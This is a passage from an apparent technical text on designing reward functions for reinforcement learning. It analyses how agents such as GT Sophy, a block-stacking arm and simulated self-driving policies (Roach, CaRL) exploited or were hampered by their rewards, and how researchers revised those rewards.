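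*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes this trouble with collisions in training GT Sophy, an agent that races against other cars. Human stewards penalise drivers for improper contact in these races, but the rules are ambiguous and the stewards' decisions depend heavily on context. The agent could learn from the game only that two cars had touched, not whether anyone deserved a penalty.

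Wurman and colleagues first tried penalising the agent for collisions according to its share of the blame. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. The paper doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that the agent could enter any collision that counted as the other car's fault without being penalised.

For the final races, Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent for every collision, whoever had caused it, and added further penalties for the worst kinds. The penalty for hitting a car from behind, for instance, grew with the square of the difference in speed. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the very fast track of the 24 Hours of Le Mans, this still left too many collisions, but increasing the penalty for any collision made the agent very timid. They therefore added a narrower penalty that applied when the agent hit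 another car from behind or from the side on a straight, and when it was in any collision in a curve except one caused by an opponent hitting it from behind. This let them discourage the contact that stewards would punish without discouraging all close racing.

The same reward weights can also produce different behaviour with different training opponents. GT Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against an aggressive opponent. In the final race at Sarthe, the stewards gave the four GT Sophy cars two penalties for excessive contact, and the four human drivers one penalty and two warnings. A single race is weak evidence of whether the weights were right. GT Sophy lost 86 to 70 in July 2021 and won 104 to 52 in October, but this improvement is also weak evidence because Wurman and colleagues had also changed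 the training, the network, the opponents and some of the agent's inputs.

### Paying for progress instead of a state

When a policy is rewarded for being in a certain state, it receives the reward again at every step it stays there. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, used such rewards to teach a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. In the final version, the arm received 0.25 for holding the brick in the air, rising to 0.5 as the brick approached the stack, and 1 for a finished stack. While designing these terms, they found that the arm sometimes avoided stacking, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward.

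With the final values, an arm that can reliably stack gets more reward by doing so, since an episode has 150 steps and the stack is rewarded on every step that remains. An unreliable arm holding the brick close to the stack gets about 0.5 per step. Trying to stack replaces that with a probability $p$ of getting 1 per step, so it increases the expected reward only if $p$ is above roughly one half, ignoring delay and second attempts. Popov and colleagues don't report the returns or the values in use when the arm failed to stack, so the behaviour may have been either an exploit or a local optimum.

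Payment for progress avoids this temptation to stay put. If $x_t$ measures how far the agent has got by step $t$, and each step pays the change in $x$, the sum telescopes, meaning that all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(x_{t+1} - x_t) = x_T - x_0$$

Without discounting, a reward for progress towards a goal gives the agent the same total for a given distance however long it takes, and nothing for standing still. But it has to penalise movement away from the goal at the same rate as it rewards movement towards it. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles near its starting point. A circle of diameter $d$ brings the bicycle $d$ closer to a distant goal on one half and takes it $d$ further away on the other. The agent therefore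 receives a reward of $d$ for every lap, and with enough laps it collects more than it could by riding to the goal. If riding away were penalised at the same rate, the total reward for each lap would be zero.

Knox describes the simplest form of the same fault. An agent on a grid receives 1 for each move towards a goal and 0 for any other move, so it can collect reward forever by stepping back and forth and gains nothing by arriving. Subtracting 1 for each move that does not approach the goal, and giving 0 for moves that do, removes the incentive to loop. But this reward fails if the goal moves or the designer was wrong about which moves lead to it. Knox recommends subtracting 1 for every move until the agent arrives, because the return then measures exactly the time taken.

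A constant penalty per step can be hard to learn from, though. According to the first draft of the GT Sophy paper, as quoted by a referee in Nature's *Peer Review File*, an agent trained with this reward did not learn to complete the track. The researchers had more success rewarding progress along the centre line, as Fuchs and colleagues had before them.

Rewarding progress alone was not enough for racing against others. If an opponent was fast enough, GT Sophy learned to follow it, which earned a large reward without the risk of a collision. Wurman and colleagues therefore added a reward for gaining ground on each nearby opponent and an equal penalty for losing ground. They included the penalty expressly to stop the agent from collecting reward by repeatedly dropping back and regaining the same distance.

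A gain and a loss of the same size cancel only if the agent weights them equally, and discounting gives more weight to whichever comes first. GT Sophy acted ten times a second with a discount factor of 0.9896. If it passed an opponent and lost the same ground ten seconds later, the loss counted only about 35% as much as the gain. The agent could therefore benefit from passing early even when the opponent was likely to pass back.

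GT Sophy's racing is consistent with this calculation. Wurman and colleagues report that it takes the first opportunity to pass on a straight, which sometimes leaves the opponent enough room to use GT Sophy's slipstream and pass it back. In the July race at another track, three GT Sophy cars ran close together and fell behind the rest of the field. J. Christian Gerdes, one of the paper's referees, thought this resulted directly from rewarding passes over a short time horizon, since an experienced driver would often follow the car ahead to catch up with the pack. He inferred this from a chart of the race, and testing it would require retraining the agent with a longer horizon.

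### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised payment for progress to any quantity that a designer can compute from the state. The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi$, which assigns a number to each state, for example the negative of the distance to the goal. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent then receives, on top of the base reward,

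$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes the terms cancel even when the agent discounts later rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount. The best policy remains the best, and all others keep their order. In a task that never ends, the final term vanishes as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

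Ng and colleagues also proved that a designer who knows nothing more about the environment can't be sure that a shaping reward of any other form will preserve the best policy. They attribute some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards. The bicycle's reward was of this kind, because it gave a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for moving away.

Potential-based shaping can change how policies rank if the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at terminal states. Suppose the potential is the percentage of the route completed, with no discounting. If the potential isn't zeroed at the end, a car that crashes at 60% keeps 60 points of shaping reward while a parked car keeps none, so shaping has changed their order. Setting the potential to zero at every terminal state corrects this, but the last step then cancels all the shaping reward the car has received, so the incentive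 to arrive has to come from the base reward. Version 3 of the traffic-light reward lets the car keep its reward for progress, so it is not potential-based shaping of some other reward.

Time limits can reopen the loophole. Suppose the designer sets the potential to zero at the destination and after a crash, but not when time runs out. A car that stops at 99% of the route until time runs out then keeps 99 points of shaping reward. If it finishes, it loses those points and gets only the base reward for arrival. If that reward is less than 99, the car scores higher by waiting just short of its destination.

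Potential-based shaping is a safe way to give a learner hints, but it also preserves any fault in the base reward. If a designer adds it to version 1 of the traffic-light reward, never leaving still earns 70 more than leaving at once.

The theorem concerns the ranking of policies and doesn't guarantee that training will find the best one. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows exactly how shaping affects algorithms that use Q-values, which are estimates of the return from taking each action in each state. A learner that starts with Q-values based on the potential makes the same updates as one that starts without them and receives the shaping rewards instead. The potential thus acts as a first guess about which states are good, and experience gradually corrects it.

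Knox warns that users often overlook the guarantee's assumptions. One is that values are stored in a table with a separate entry for each state, whereas most driving policies use neural networks. The method is also rare in driving research. Of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and his colleagues examined most closely, none used a recognised safe method, and only two acknowledged shaping the reward.

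### Multiplying instead of adding

When a reward function adds its terms, a policy can make up for a poor result on one term with a good result on another. Under Roach's reward, for example, a stationary car still received reward for its position and orientation. If the reward function instead multiplies progress by a factor between 0 and 1 that measures how well the car is driving, a car that makes no progress gets no reward, whatever its position and orientation.

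Multiplying a reward to penalize an infraction opens a loophole if the reward can be negative. Suppose a car loses 4 for reversing, and an infraction multiplies its reward by 0.5. A car that commits the infraction while reversing loses only 2, so the intended penalty raises its reward. The designer can avoid this by applying the factor only to positive rewards and subtracting penalties separately.

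A factor that still applies after the infraction also reduces the value of the rest of the drive. If the factor is 0.5 and 40% of the route remains, finishing is worth 20 points rather than 40, which may no longer justify the risk of a crash. The exponential penalty in CARLA's driving score created a similar incentive to stop early. If the factor applies only while the infraction lasts, the rest of the drive keeps its full value.

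For GT Sophy, Wurman and colleagues multiplied the progress reward by zero while the car was off the course, to reduce the incentive to cut corners. They also penalized time off the course in proportion to the square of the car's speed, because a fast cut could gain a lot of ground. At Sarthe, corners were especially easy to cut and speeds were much higher. Squaring those speeds would have produced enormous penalties, so they made the penalty there proportional to speed and doubled it in the first and last chicanes. In those chicanes, they also removed the reward for passing when the car went off the course.

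Cancelling the reward for progress in some places stops the sum from telescoping. A car could leave the course, reverse without losing any reward, return, and be rewarded again for the same stretch. Wurman and colleagues do not report this behaviour, and it would be pointless on a racing circuit, where driving forward always earns more progress, and faster. On a route that ends, the same reward could make repeating a stretch endlessly more rewarding than reaching the destination. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only distance beyond the furthest point the car has reached so far.

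### Capping the total

Rewarding only new distance also caps the total reward, because a car can't complete more than 100% of its route. A cap removes exploits that depend on collecting the same reward indefinitely, such as waiting through green lights under Roach's reward or riding the bicycle in circles.

A cap on the progress reward that is set too low gives the policy a new reason to stop early. If a car earns one point for each percent of the route, up to a maximum of 80, it gains nothing by driving the last fifth. Any risk of a penalty there then makes it better to park at 80%. The reward should therefore reach its cap only when the task is complete.

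Designers also sometimes clip individual rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest value inside it. Knox lists clipping among the traps in reward design and gives the example of a reward of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for reaching the destination. If every trip ends in one or the other, driving is worth more than staying parked only when the car collides in fewer than about one in a million trips. If the training software clips every reward to between −1 and 1, that threshold rises to half of all trips, so the learner trains on a much less cautious reward function than the one the designer wrote.

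### Ending the episode

A car that can keep collecting reward after a crash has less reason to avoid crashing. Ending the episode at the crash removes the reward the car could still have earned, which acts as a penalty that shrinks as the car progresses along the route. In version 3 of the traffic-light reward, even if $T$ is zero, the car loses 99 points of possible progress by crashing after 1% of the route, but only 5 by crashing after 95%. A designer may therefore still need a separate crash penalty to make the car careful near the end.

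The effect reverses if the expected return from continuing, $V$, is negative. Ending the episode with a penalty of $T$ is better whenever $V < -T$. For example, if each step has a penalty of 1 and a lost car is expected to need 50 more steps, it loses 40 less by crashing for a penalty of 10. To rule this out, the crash penalty has to exceed the most that the car could lose by continuing.

Episodes can also end on success, which creates the opposite problem. An agent that earns reward on the way to its goal stops earning it when it arrives, so the reward for arrival has to exceed whatever the agent could still collect by delaying.

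### Adding a survival bonus

A designer who finds that a policy ends its episodes early may add a constant bonus $b$ for every step. This raises the return of an $N$-step episode by $bN$ and so favours longer episodes. With this bonus, a car in version 3 of the traffic-light reward earns $100 + 20b$ if it leaves at once and $100 + 100b$ if it leaves at the ninth green. Any positive bonus therefore gives a higher return for arriving at the last moment. If $b$ is above 1.25, even a car that never leaves earns more than one that leaves at once.

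Knox states that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged if all possible continuations from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or after a failure usually don't meet this condition. Rewarding survival also rewards any safe way to pass the time, as when the plane in Pan and colleagues' Riverraid experiment stalled at the start while the clock ran.

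A negative constant, or step cost, encourages the car to hurry and makes standing still less attractive. Suppose version 3 charges 0.1 per step and a crash costs 10. A car that stands still for the whole episode gets −10. A beginner that covers 1% of the route and crashes on its first step gets −9.1, so moving is again the better choice. But this also rewards crashing on purpose when the car has no prospect of completing the route. Raising the crash penalty to 12 would remove that incentive but make standing still the better choice again. A beginner avoids both outcomes only if some of its attempts get further before they fail.

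### Removing a term

If the exploit depends on one term, the designer can delete it. Let $H(\pi)$ be what the term contributes to the return of policy $\pi$. Deleting it makes some other policy $\pi'$ better than the intended one if

$$H(\pi_{\text{int}}) - H(\pi') > J_R(\pi_{\text{int}}) - J_R(\pi')$$

The term must have contributed more than the intended behaviour's entire lead. A designer who has recorded each term's contribution for several behaviours can check this before retraining.

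Wurman and colleagues tested individual reward terms by training versions of GT Sophy without them. When they removed parts of the collision penalties, the agent became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged it much too unsportsmanlike. Without the reward for passing, it scored worse in team races. Without the penalty for leaving the course, it went off more often, but its laps also became slower. The penalty had evidently helped the agent learn to drive fast as well as restrained it, though the researchers don't explain how.

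Removing a shaping term brings the reward closer to the task but may leave too little guidance for learning. The four rewards that Popov and colleagues compared for block stacking show this when read in order from most to least shaped.

| What the reward pays for | Result with both bricks on the table at the start |
|---|---|
| A finished stack | No progress on the full task |
| Also lifting the first brick | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
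| Also having the gripper close to the first brick | Learned to grasp much sooner, but did not get beyond grasping |
| Also smooth payments as the gripper nears the brick and the held brick nears the stack | Learned the full task |

The added rewards caused other failures besides the arm's tendency not to stack. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that was unsuitable for stacking, because the rewards for reaching and grasping did not depend on how it held the brick. In another, the arm flipped the brick over instead of lifting it, because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Reducing that reward would have made flipping less valuable but left the measurement wrong, so in this case the designer has to correct what the reward measures. Popov and colleagues list these failures but do not describe the revision that followed each one.

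They also trained the arm without the shaping terms. They started each episode at a random point along the path of a controller that could already do the task, rather than always with both bricks on the table. The arm often began close to success, so a reward for the finished stack alone was enough. All the training runs produced robust policies within a million steps, whereas the full set of shaping terms had required up to ten million from the ordinary starting positions. This removed the loopholes in the shaping terms, but it required a working controller or a human demonstrator first.

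## How the reward for simulated driving was revised

Between 2019 and 2025, several research teams published reward functions for driving in city traffic, most of which built on an earlier one. No team kept a log of the whole sequence. The separate papers used different simulators, learning algorithms and test routes, so a higher score in a later paper doesn't by itself show that the reward had improved.

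### Forward speed on empty roads

The simplest reward function rewards forward speed and ends the episode at the first infraction. Jaeger and colleagues trace it to *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2019), a paper on keeping a car in its lane on an empty street. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) write in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* that the paper's policy controlled only the steering and learned on a real car.

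Several teams found this reward too simple for roads with other traffic. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023) had a different problem because its reward left out speed and penalised only collisions and leaving the road. Jaeger and colleagues point out that if other drivers react to the car, it can maximise this reward by standing still forever. The policy learned to drive only because it also imitated human drivers, and because recorded traffic doesn't react and would run into a stationary car.

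### Desired speed, position and heading

Toromanoff and colleagues trained a policy to drive through CARLA's towns using a single front camera. At each step, their software calculated a desired speed and position for the car and rewarded it for being close to both. The desired speed was 40 km/h on a clear road and fell steadily to zero as the car approached a red light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. The car received 1 per step for driving at the desired speed, and less the more its speed differed. A penalty for position rose from 0 at the centre of the lane to 1 per step at 2 metres away. The episode ended with a reward of −1 if the car strayed more than 2 metres from the centre, hit something, ran a red light or stopped for no reason.

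The trained cars swerved from side to side because this earned almost as much reward as driving straight. If the position penalty is proportional to the distance from the centre, a car that swings 20 cm to either side is about 13 cm off-centre on average and loses about 0.06 per step, while it receives 1 per step for its speed.

Toromanoff and colleagues therefore added a penalty for the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the lane. They later tested the reward by training policies with individual parts of it removed.

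| Version trained | Intersections crossed | Traffic lights passed without infraction | Pedestrians passed without collision | Average angle to the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.8% | 98.3% | 81.6% | 0.84° |
| No penalty for angle | 64.7% | 99% | 77.7% | 1.39° |
| Full reward, but the policy chooses changes in steering | 64.5% | 98.7% | 85.1% | 1.64° |
| Constant desired speed | 50.3% | 31% | 42% | 1.51° |

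One would expect a penalty on the car's angle to the road to reduce that angle. The rise in intersections crossed is better evidence that the revision helped, since the penalty isn't based on intersections.

The swerving also had causes other than the reward. When the policy chose how much to change the steering instead of choosing a steering angle, the car swerved more than it did without the new penalty. In early trials with only five possible steering angles, the car also swerved and couldn't stay in its lane. Averaging the decisions of three successive versions of the policy reduced the swerving considerably. The penalty may have partly made up for a coarse set of actions.

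The last row comes close to testing the older reward in traffic. With a constant desired speed, the policy could learn to brake only from the −1 penalty and the end of the episode. It ran about 70% of the lights, and since lights were green only a quarter of the time, it was hardly responding to them. Stopping probably earned more, because a car that runs a red light loses 1 and all the reward it could still have collected, while a car that waits loses only the reward for the time it waits. So unless later rewards were very heavily discounted, the policy ran the lights because it had failed to learn to brake, not because it had found an exploit.

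A policy trained with the full reward won the camera-only track of the CARLA driving challenge. According to Jaeger and colleagues, the reward's general design then became the usual one for reinforcement learning in CARLA.

### Roach

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, kept these three terms when they trained Roach, whose driving other networks were meant to imitate. They added a penalty for abrupt steering, again to prevent swerving, and made the penalty for collisions and for running lights and stop signs grow with speed. The reward per step is

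$$r = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{desired}}|}{6} - 0.5\,d - \theta - 0.1\,c + r_{\text{end}}$$

Here $v$ is the speed in metres per second, $d$ is the distance from the centre of the lane in metres and $\theta$ is the angle to the lane in radians. The term $c$ is 1 if the steering, on a scale from −1 to 1, has changed by more than 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The last term is zero until the episode ends. It is then $-1 - v$ if the car has collided or run a red light or stop sign, and −1 if it has strayed more than 3.5 metres from its route or has hardly moved for 90 seconds.

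Zhang and colleagues described two faults in their reward, both in the rules that detected obstacles to set the desired speed. On multi-lane roads, the rules counted vehicles in neighbouring lanes as obstacles, and Roach learned to slow down for them. The rules also covered only a sector of about 40 degrees, which missed vehicles and pedestrians to the right, and Roach tended to collide after right turns. Zhang and colleagues credited the speed term with much of Roach's success but suggested using either a better obstacle detector or a less artificial reward without the rules.

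Jaeger and colleagues later found other faults, including the waiting at green lights. The 3.5-metre limit kept the car from choosing its own lane. It had to make the lane changes that a route planner had set in advance without regard to traffic. If another car was coming up in the new lane, Roach should have stopped in the middle of the road to let it pass, but often changed lanes anyway and collided.

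Roach outperformed CARLA's rule-based Autopilot in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, but the routes in those tests had no staged hazards. When Jaeger and colleagues retrained Roach on routes with staged hazards, its driving score was 22.

### Think2Drive

*Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy for the 39 kinds of staged hazard in CARLA's second leaderboard. The policy learned inside a world model, a neural network that imitates the simulator and runs much faster. It earned reward for driving at an appropriate speed and for distance travelled, and lost reward for leaving the planned path and for changing its steering. Li and colleagues included the steering penalty because learned policies have difficulty holding the wheel steady on a straight road. This was the third reward in a row to include a measure against unsteady steering. In an ablation, removing the penalty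 made the steering less stable and collisions more likely.

Li and colleagues also found that training could get stuck in a local optimum, which they did not treat as a fault of the reward. Some hazards require the car to keep its distance, such as when the car ahead brakes suddenly, while others require it to push into fast traffic. A policy could master one kind of behaviour and then fail to learn the other. Partway through training, they reset the policy's network to random values but kept the world model, so the new policy could learn from accurate predictions.

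It's hard to judge how well this reward worked. Think2Drive reportedly achieved a driving score of 56.8 on the leaderboard's official test routes, but Jaeger and colleagues doubt that these routes were unmodified. The unmodified routes contain roughly 90 hazards each, and the policy handled an average of 84% of hazards without an infraction. In a simulation based on that rate, they got about 14 infractions per route and an average driving score of 0.6. They also trained their own version of Think2Drive, which scored 7 on the routes where Roach scored 22. But the original code was not public, and they had to infer several settings that the paper omitted, so the score of 7 is weak evidence about the reward.

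### CaRL and the reward for route completion

Jaeger and colleagues stopped calculating a desired speed and rewarded their policy, CaRL, only for progress along its route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes during step $t$. Each $p_{t,i}$ is a soft penalty, a factor between 0 and 1 that reduces the reward for this progress while the car drives badly in some respect. $T$ is a penalty at the end of the episode.

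The revised reward followed three principles. The total reward should be finite, so that a car can't collect it indefinitely. The reward should specify what the car has to achieve but leave open how the car achieves it. A policy that is optimal under the reward should also be optimal under the performance metric.

| What the car does in CARLA | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Hits anything, or runs a red light | Episode ends, $T = 1$ |
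| Leaves the road, or crosses a stop sign without stopping | Episode ends, $T = 0$ |
| Strays more than 30 m from the route, or moves no faster than 0.1 m/s for over 90 seconds | Episode ends, $T = 0$ |
| Drives on the pavement or in lanes for oncoming traffic | Factor of 0 |
| Drives off-centre in its lane, outside intersections | Factor falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Exceeds the speed limit | Factor falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
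| Would hit another road user within a second if everyone kept their speed | Factor of 0.5 for the next 500 steps |
| Exceeds $n$ of six limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | Factor of $1 - n/12$ for the next 500 steps |

The penalty for a crash is deliberately small, at 1 point, so that policies early in training don't learn to avoid driving. The training routes are 1 km long, so a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres. An early policy that keeps to its lane for more than about 10 metres before crashing therefore earns more than one that stays parked.

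A car that crashes also loses the reward for the rest of the route, but discounting makes this loss much smaller than the remaining percentage suggests. The trained CaRL averaged 16.4 km/h, or about 0.46 metres per step, which would earn 0.046 points per step on a training route. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaeger and colleagues used, all future progress is worth at most 4.6 points. The car therefore loses about 5.6 points if it crashes in the middle of the route, and little more than 1 if it crashes just before the destination. This is also why the car should stop at red lights. Waiting only delays the 4.6 points, while running the light loses them and one more.

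The reward doesn't completely follow the second principle, because it penalises the car for straying from the centre of the lane. This penalty concerns how the car drives, and Knox and colleagues had counted rewards for staying near the centre as shaping. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty because without it the car learned to drive but ignored the lanes and used the whole width of the road.

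The penalties that last 500 steps could also reward a short pause. If a recent near-collision has halved the reward for progress, and both the end of the penalty and the destination are less than about seven seconds away, the car would get more reward by stopping until the penalty expires. But Jaeger and colleagues gave only the critic the time remaining on the penalty, so such a pause would be hard for the policy to time, and they don't report one.

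### The comparison with Roach's reward

Jaeger and colleagues trained policies on both rewards with two mini-batch sizes. The table shows the average driving score over five training runs and the standard deviation between runs.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The better score with CaRL's reward is only 4 points above the better score with the other reward. That is little more than the standard error of the difference, which is about 3.4 points with five runs each. The stronger evidence for CaRL's reward is that it still worked with the larger mini-batch, which Jaeger and colleagues needed to train on many simulators in parallel.

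CaRL attributes the score of 2, which Roach's reward produced with the larger mini-batch, to the local optimum of standing still. The paper hypothesizes that larger mini-batches average out the random variation between updates that might otherwise free a policy from such an optimum. But the policy had started to accelerate by the end of training and had not yet learned to steer, so it may also have needed more time. Training apparently used 10 million recorded steps with both mini-batch sizes. The larger mini-batch came from collecting four times as many steps before each round of updates, so the policy would have received only a quarter as many updates. CaRL's reward worked with the same number of updates, so Roach's reward was at least slower to learn from.

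The comparison also left out Roach's exploration hints, which dealt with cars that stood still. When an episode ended because the car was blocked, Zhang and colleagues' method made acceleration more likely in the situations from the last ten seconds. Jaeger and colleagues list the hints among the settings for the original Roach but not for this comparison. They don't report whether the hints would have helped at a mini-batch size of 1,024.

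### Why the car waited at green lights

Under Roach's reward, a car receives the maximum speed reward of 1 per step both when it is stationary at a red light and when it drives at 6 metres per second on a clear road. At a green light, only a moving car receives this reward, so a perfect driver accumulates more than a car that waits for the next red.

In the earlier traffic-light example, waiting earned more because the car stopped collecting reward once it reached its destination. Zhang and colleagues don't end the episode on arrival but give the car a new destination, so it can keep earning reward by driving. If Jaeger and colleagues ended episodes on arrival when they retrained Roach, waiting could still have earned more near the end of a route.

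A bad driver can earn more by waiting than by driving, wherever it is. Suppose lights are green for a quarter of the time, as Toromanoff and colleagues report. A car that waits forever then averages 0.75 per step, or about 75 in total with a discount factor of 0.99, while a perfect driver earns 100. A driver that does everything right until it crashes at full speed loses 7 at the crash and all later reward. If its chance of crashing is small and the same at each step, it earns less than 75 if it crashes more often than about once every 33 seconds, as most beginners probably do.

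Waiting was therefore a local optimum by the return comparison, at least under the settings that Zhang and colleagues published. A policy that couldn't yet drive safely got its highest return by waiting, but waiting kept it from practising. This fits the observations of Jaeger and colleagues, who saw a car wait at a green light after about 2 million training steps and found that in many runs the policy had stopped doing so by the end of training.

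The rule that ended an episode after 90 seconds without movement could hardly discourage waiting, because at ten steps a second, discounting reduces a penalty 90 seconds away to about one ten-thousandth of its size. Roach also had no input showing how long it had been stationary.

The trained policies still slowed down for green lights, and this may have increased their reward even late in training. In Jaeger and colleagues' example, the car approached a green light at 4 metres per second and slowed to 3. At 4 metres per second it received only about 0.67 per step for its speed, so stopping at a red light would have raised that reward to 1 and removed the risk of a collision. A car that could drive safely at 6 metres per second would have gained nothing by stopping. Jaeger and colleagues only presume that the car slowed so that the light would turn red before it arrived, and they don't report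 returns. One could test whether slowing increased the reward by having a rule-based driver such as Autopilot drive the same routes and scoring both drivers with Roach's reward.

The revision still makes sense under this diagnosis, because CaRL gives no reward for standing at a traffic light, whatever its colour. A policy early in training therefore no longer has a safe way to earn reward without driving.

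### Where CaRL's score came from

The finished CaRL scored 64, compared with 22 for Roach. Jaeger and colleagues report most of the changes between the two one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. Each row in this table includes the changes above it.

| Change | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Roach's reward and original settings | 22 |
| PPO settings from experiments with Atari games, and the average action instead of the most likely one | 34 |
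| CaRL's reward and a mini-batch of 1,024 | 38 |
| Three passes over each set of recordings instead of four | 40 |
| A normalisation layer in the network | 42 |
| Extra information for the critic | 41 |
| A restricted range of action distributions | 41 |
| A wider view, with the route shown only at intersections | 31 |
| 300 million steps instead of 10 million, and a mini-batch of 16,384 | 64 |

The largest gain, 33 points, came from more training with larger mini-batches. Another 12 came from settings unrelated to the reward. Changing the reward and the mini-batch size together added 4. Jaeger and colleagues argue that the new reward made the later increase in scale possible. The result with mini-batches of 1,024 supports this, but they didn't train with Roach's reward for 300 million steps, so nobody knows how much of the final lead is due to the reward.

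The rule-based PDM-Lite, which has advance information about the hazards, still scored 73. CaRL drove about 31% faster than PDM-Lite but completed only 82% of the distance on average. It scored 2 points more than PlanT, a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite.

### Changing the policy's view of the route

Jaeger and colleagues had let the car stray up to 30 metres from the route instead of 3.5, so CaRL's reward no longer forced it into the lanes chosen by the route planner. The car followed them anyway, and continued to have collisions where the planned route changed lanes. The policy's overhead picture showed this route as a line along the whole road. Jaeger and colleagues suspected that the policy had learned to steer by the line and ignored the lane markings.

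They removed the line everywhere except at intersections, where the car needs it to know which way to turn. The policy then learned to choose its own lanes. They also showed the policy a larger area so that it could see fast cars earlier. The rate of collisions with vehicles fell from 1.41 to 0.91, but the car sometimes took the wrong turn. Average route completion fell from 94% to 63%, and the driving score from 41 to 31. Because they made both changes at once, the scores don't show how much each contributed. More training recovered much of the lost route completion, but missing a motorway exit remained one of the finished policy's two most common failures.

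Penalizing lane changes into the path of another car, a natural response to the original collisions, would have left the line in the picture, which was probably why the car changed lanes there. A designer who removes a constraint from the reward should therefore check whether the observations still cue the policy to follow it.

### A survival bonus for nuPlan

A nuPlan simulation runs for its full 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route earlier, and a reward for route completion gives the car nothing to gain or lose after that point. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions. They therefore added a constant reward for every step the car survives:

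$$r_t^{*} = (1 - s)\,r_t + \frac{100\,s}{N}$$

$N$ is the number of steps, 150, and $s$ is 0.6. The total still can't exceed 100, but 60 of those points are now for surviving and only 40 for the route.

The revision rewards standing still again. A car that stops at once and stays stopped gets close to 60 points. It can't lose them through a collision, because Jaeger and colleagues ignore collisions while the car is stationary, some of which it could not have avoided. Ignoring discounting, a moving car that either finishes its route or crashes halfway has to finish more than about a fifth of its attempts to outscore the stationary car. Without the bonus, even driving half the route would have scored more than standing still. The loophole may have mattered little because nuPlan starts the car at the speed of the recorded human driver, so the policy gets practice at driving whether or not it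 would have set off by itself.

CaRL scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic. Diffusion Planner, which imitates human drivers, scored 89.6 and 82.7, and the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues do not report scores for training without the bonus.

They adapted other parts of the reward to nuPlan's score. For example, they dropped the penalty for running a red light, because the score doesn't count red-light violations and the recorded human drivers often appear to commit them, partly because of errors in the data. The revised reward gives a policy no incentive to stop at a red light except to avoid a collision.

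For their best result on nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues gave up much of the simple design. nuPlan's score weights route completion, time to collision, speed and comfort in the proportions 5:5:4:2. Their new reward summed these four terms in the same proportions, instead of multiplying route completion by the other three. They also doubled training to a billion steps. The scores rose to 93.9 and 93.1, higher than PDM-Closed's, though again two things had changed at once, the reward and the length of training.

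Under this weighted sum, a car that stands still can get 11 of the 16 parts, which is full marks for everything except route completion. nuPlan's score prevents this with a separate factor for failing to make progress. When Jaeger and colleagues tried the reward in CARLA, where cars don't start at a human driver's speed, policies got stuck in the local optimum of not driving, and performance suffered as a result. They recommend the reward only for getting the highest possible score on nuPlan.

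### Whether the reward and the driving score agree

A drive without infractions gets the maximum of both CaRL's reward and CARLA's driving score, as Jaeger and colleagues intended, provided the car is fast enough. The leaderboard penalises driving too slowly, while the reward has no term for slowness and encourages speed only through discounting. PDM-Lite, which drives slowly, commits about 4.5 times as many infractions for low speed as CaRL. Even a drive with a perfect driving score can lose reward for discomfort or for driving off-centre.

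CaRL's reward and the driving score can rank imperfect drives differently. Suppose one car collides after 10% of its route but still finishes, while another stops after 30% without an infraction. If the collision multiplies the driving score by 0.65, the first car scores 65 and the second 30. Under CaRL's reward, however, the episode ends at the collision, so without discounting the first car gets 9 points and the second 30. A designer who compared two half-trained policies by return could therefore pick the one with the lower driving score.

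The reward and the driving score can both be wrong even where they agree. CARLA counts a collision as the car's fault when another vehicle hits it from behind, and CaRL's reward ends the episode after any collision, whoever caused it. In one of CARLA's staged hazards, as Li and colleagues describe it, a crossing vehicle runs a red light while the car is going straight through an intersection. CaRL's other common failure happens here, because the crossing vehicle doesn't react and often hits CaRL from behind. A human judge would blame the other driver, but the policy is penalized as if it had caused the collision.

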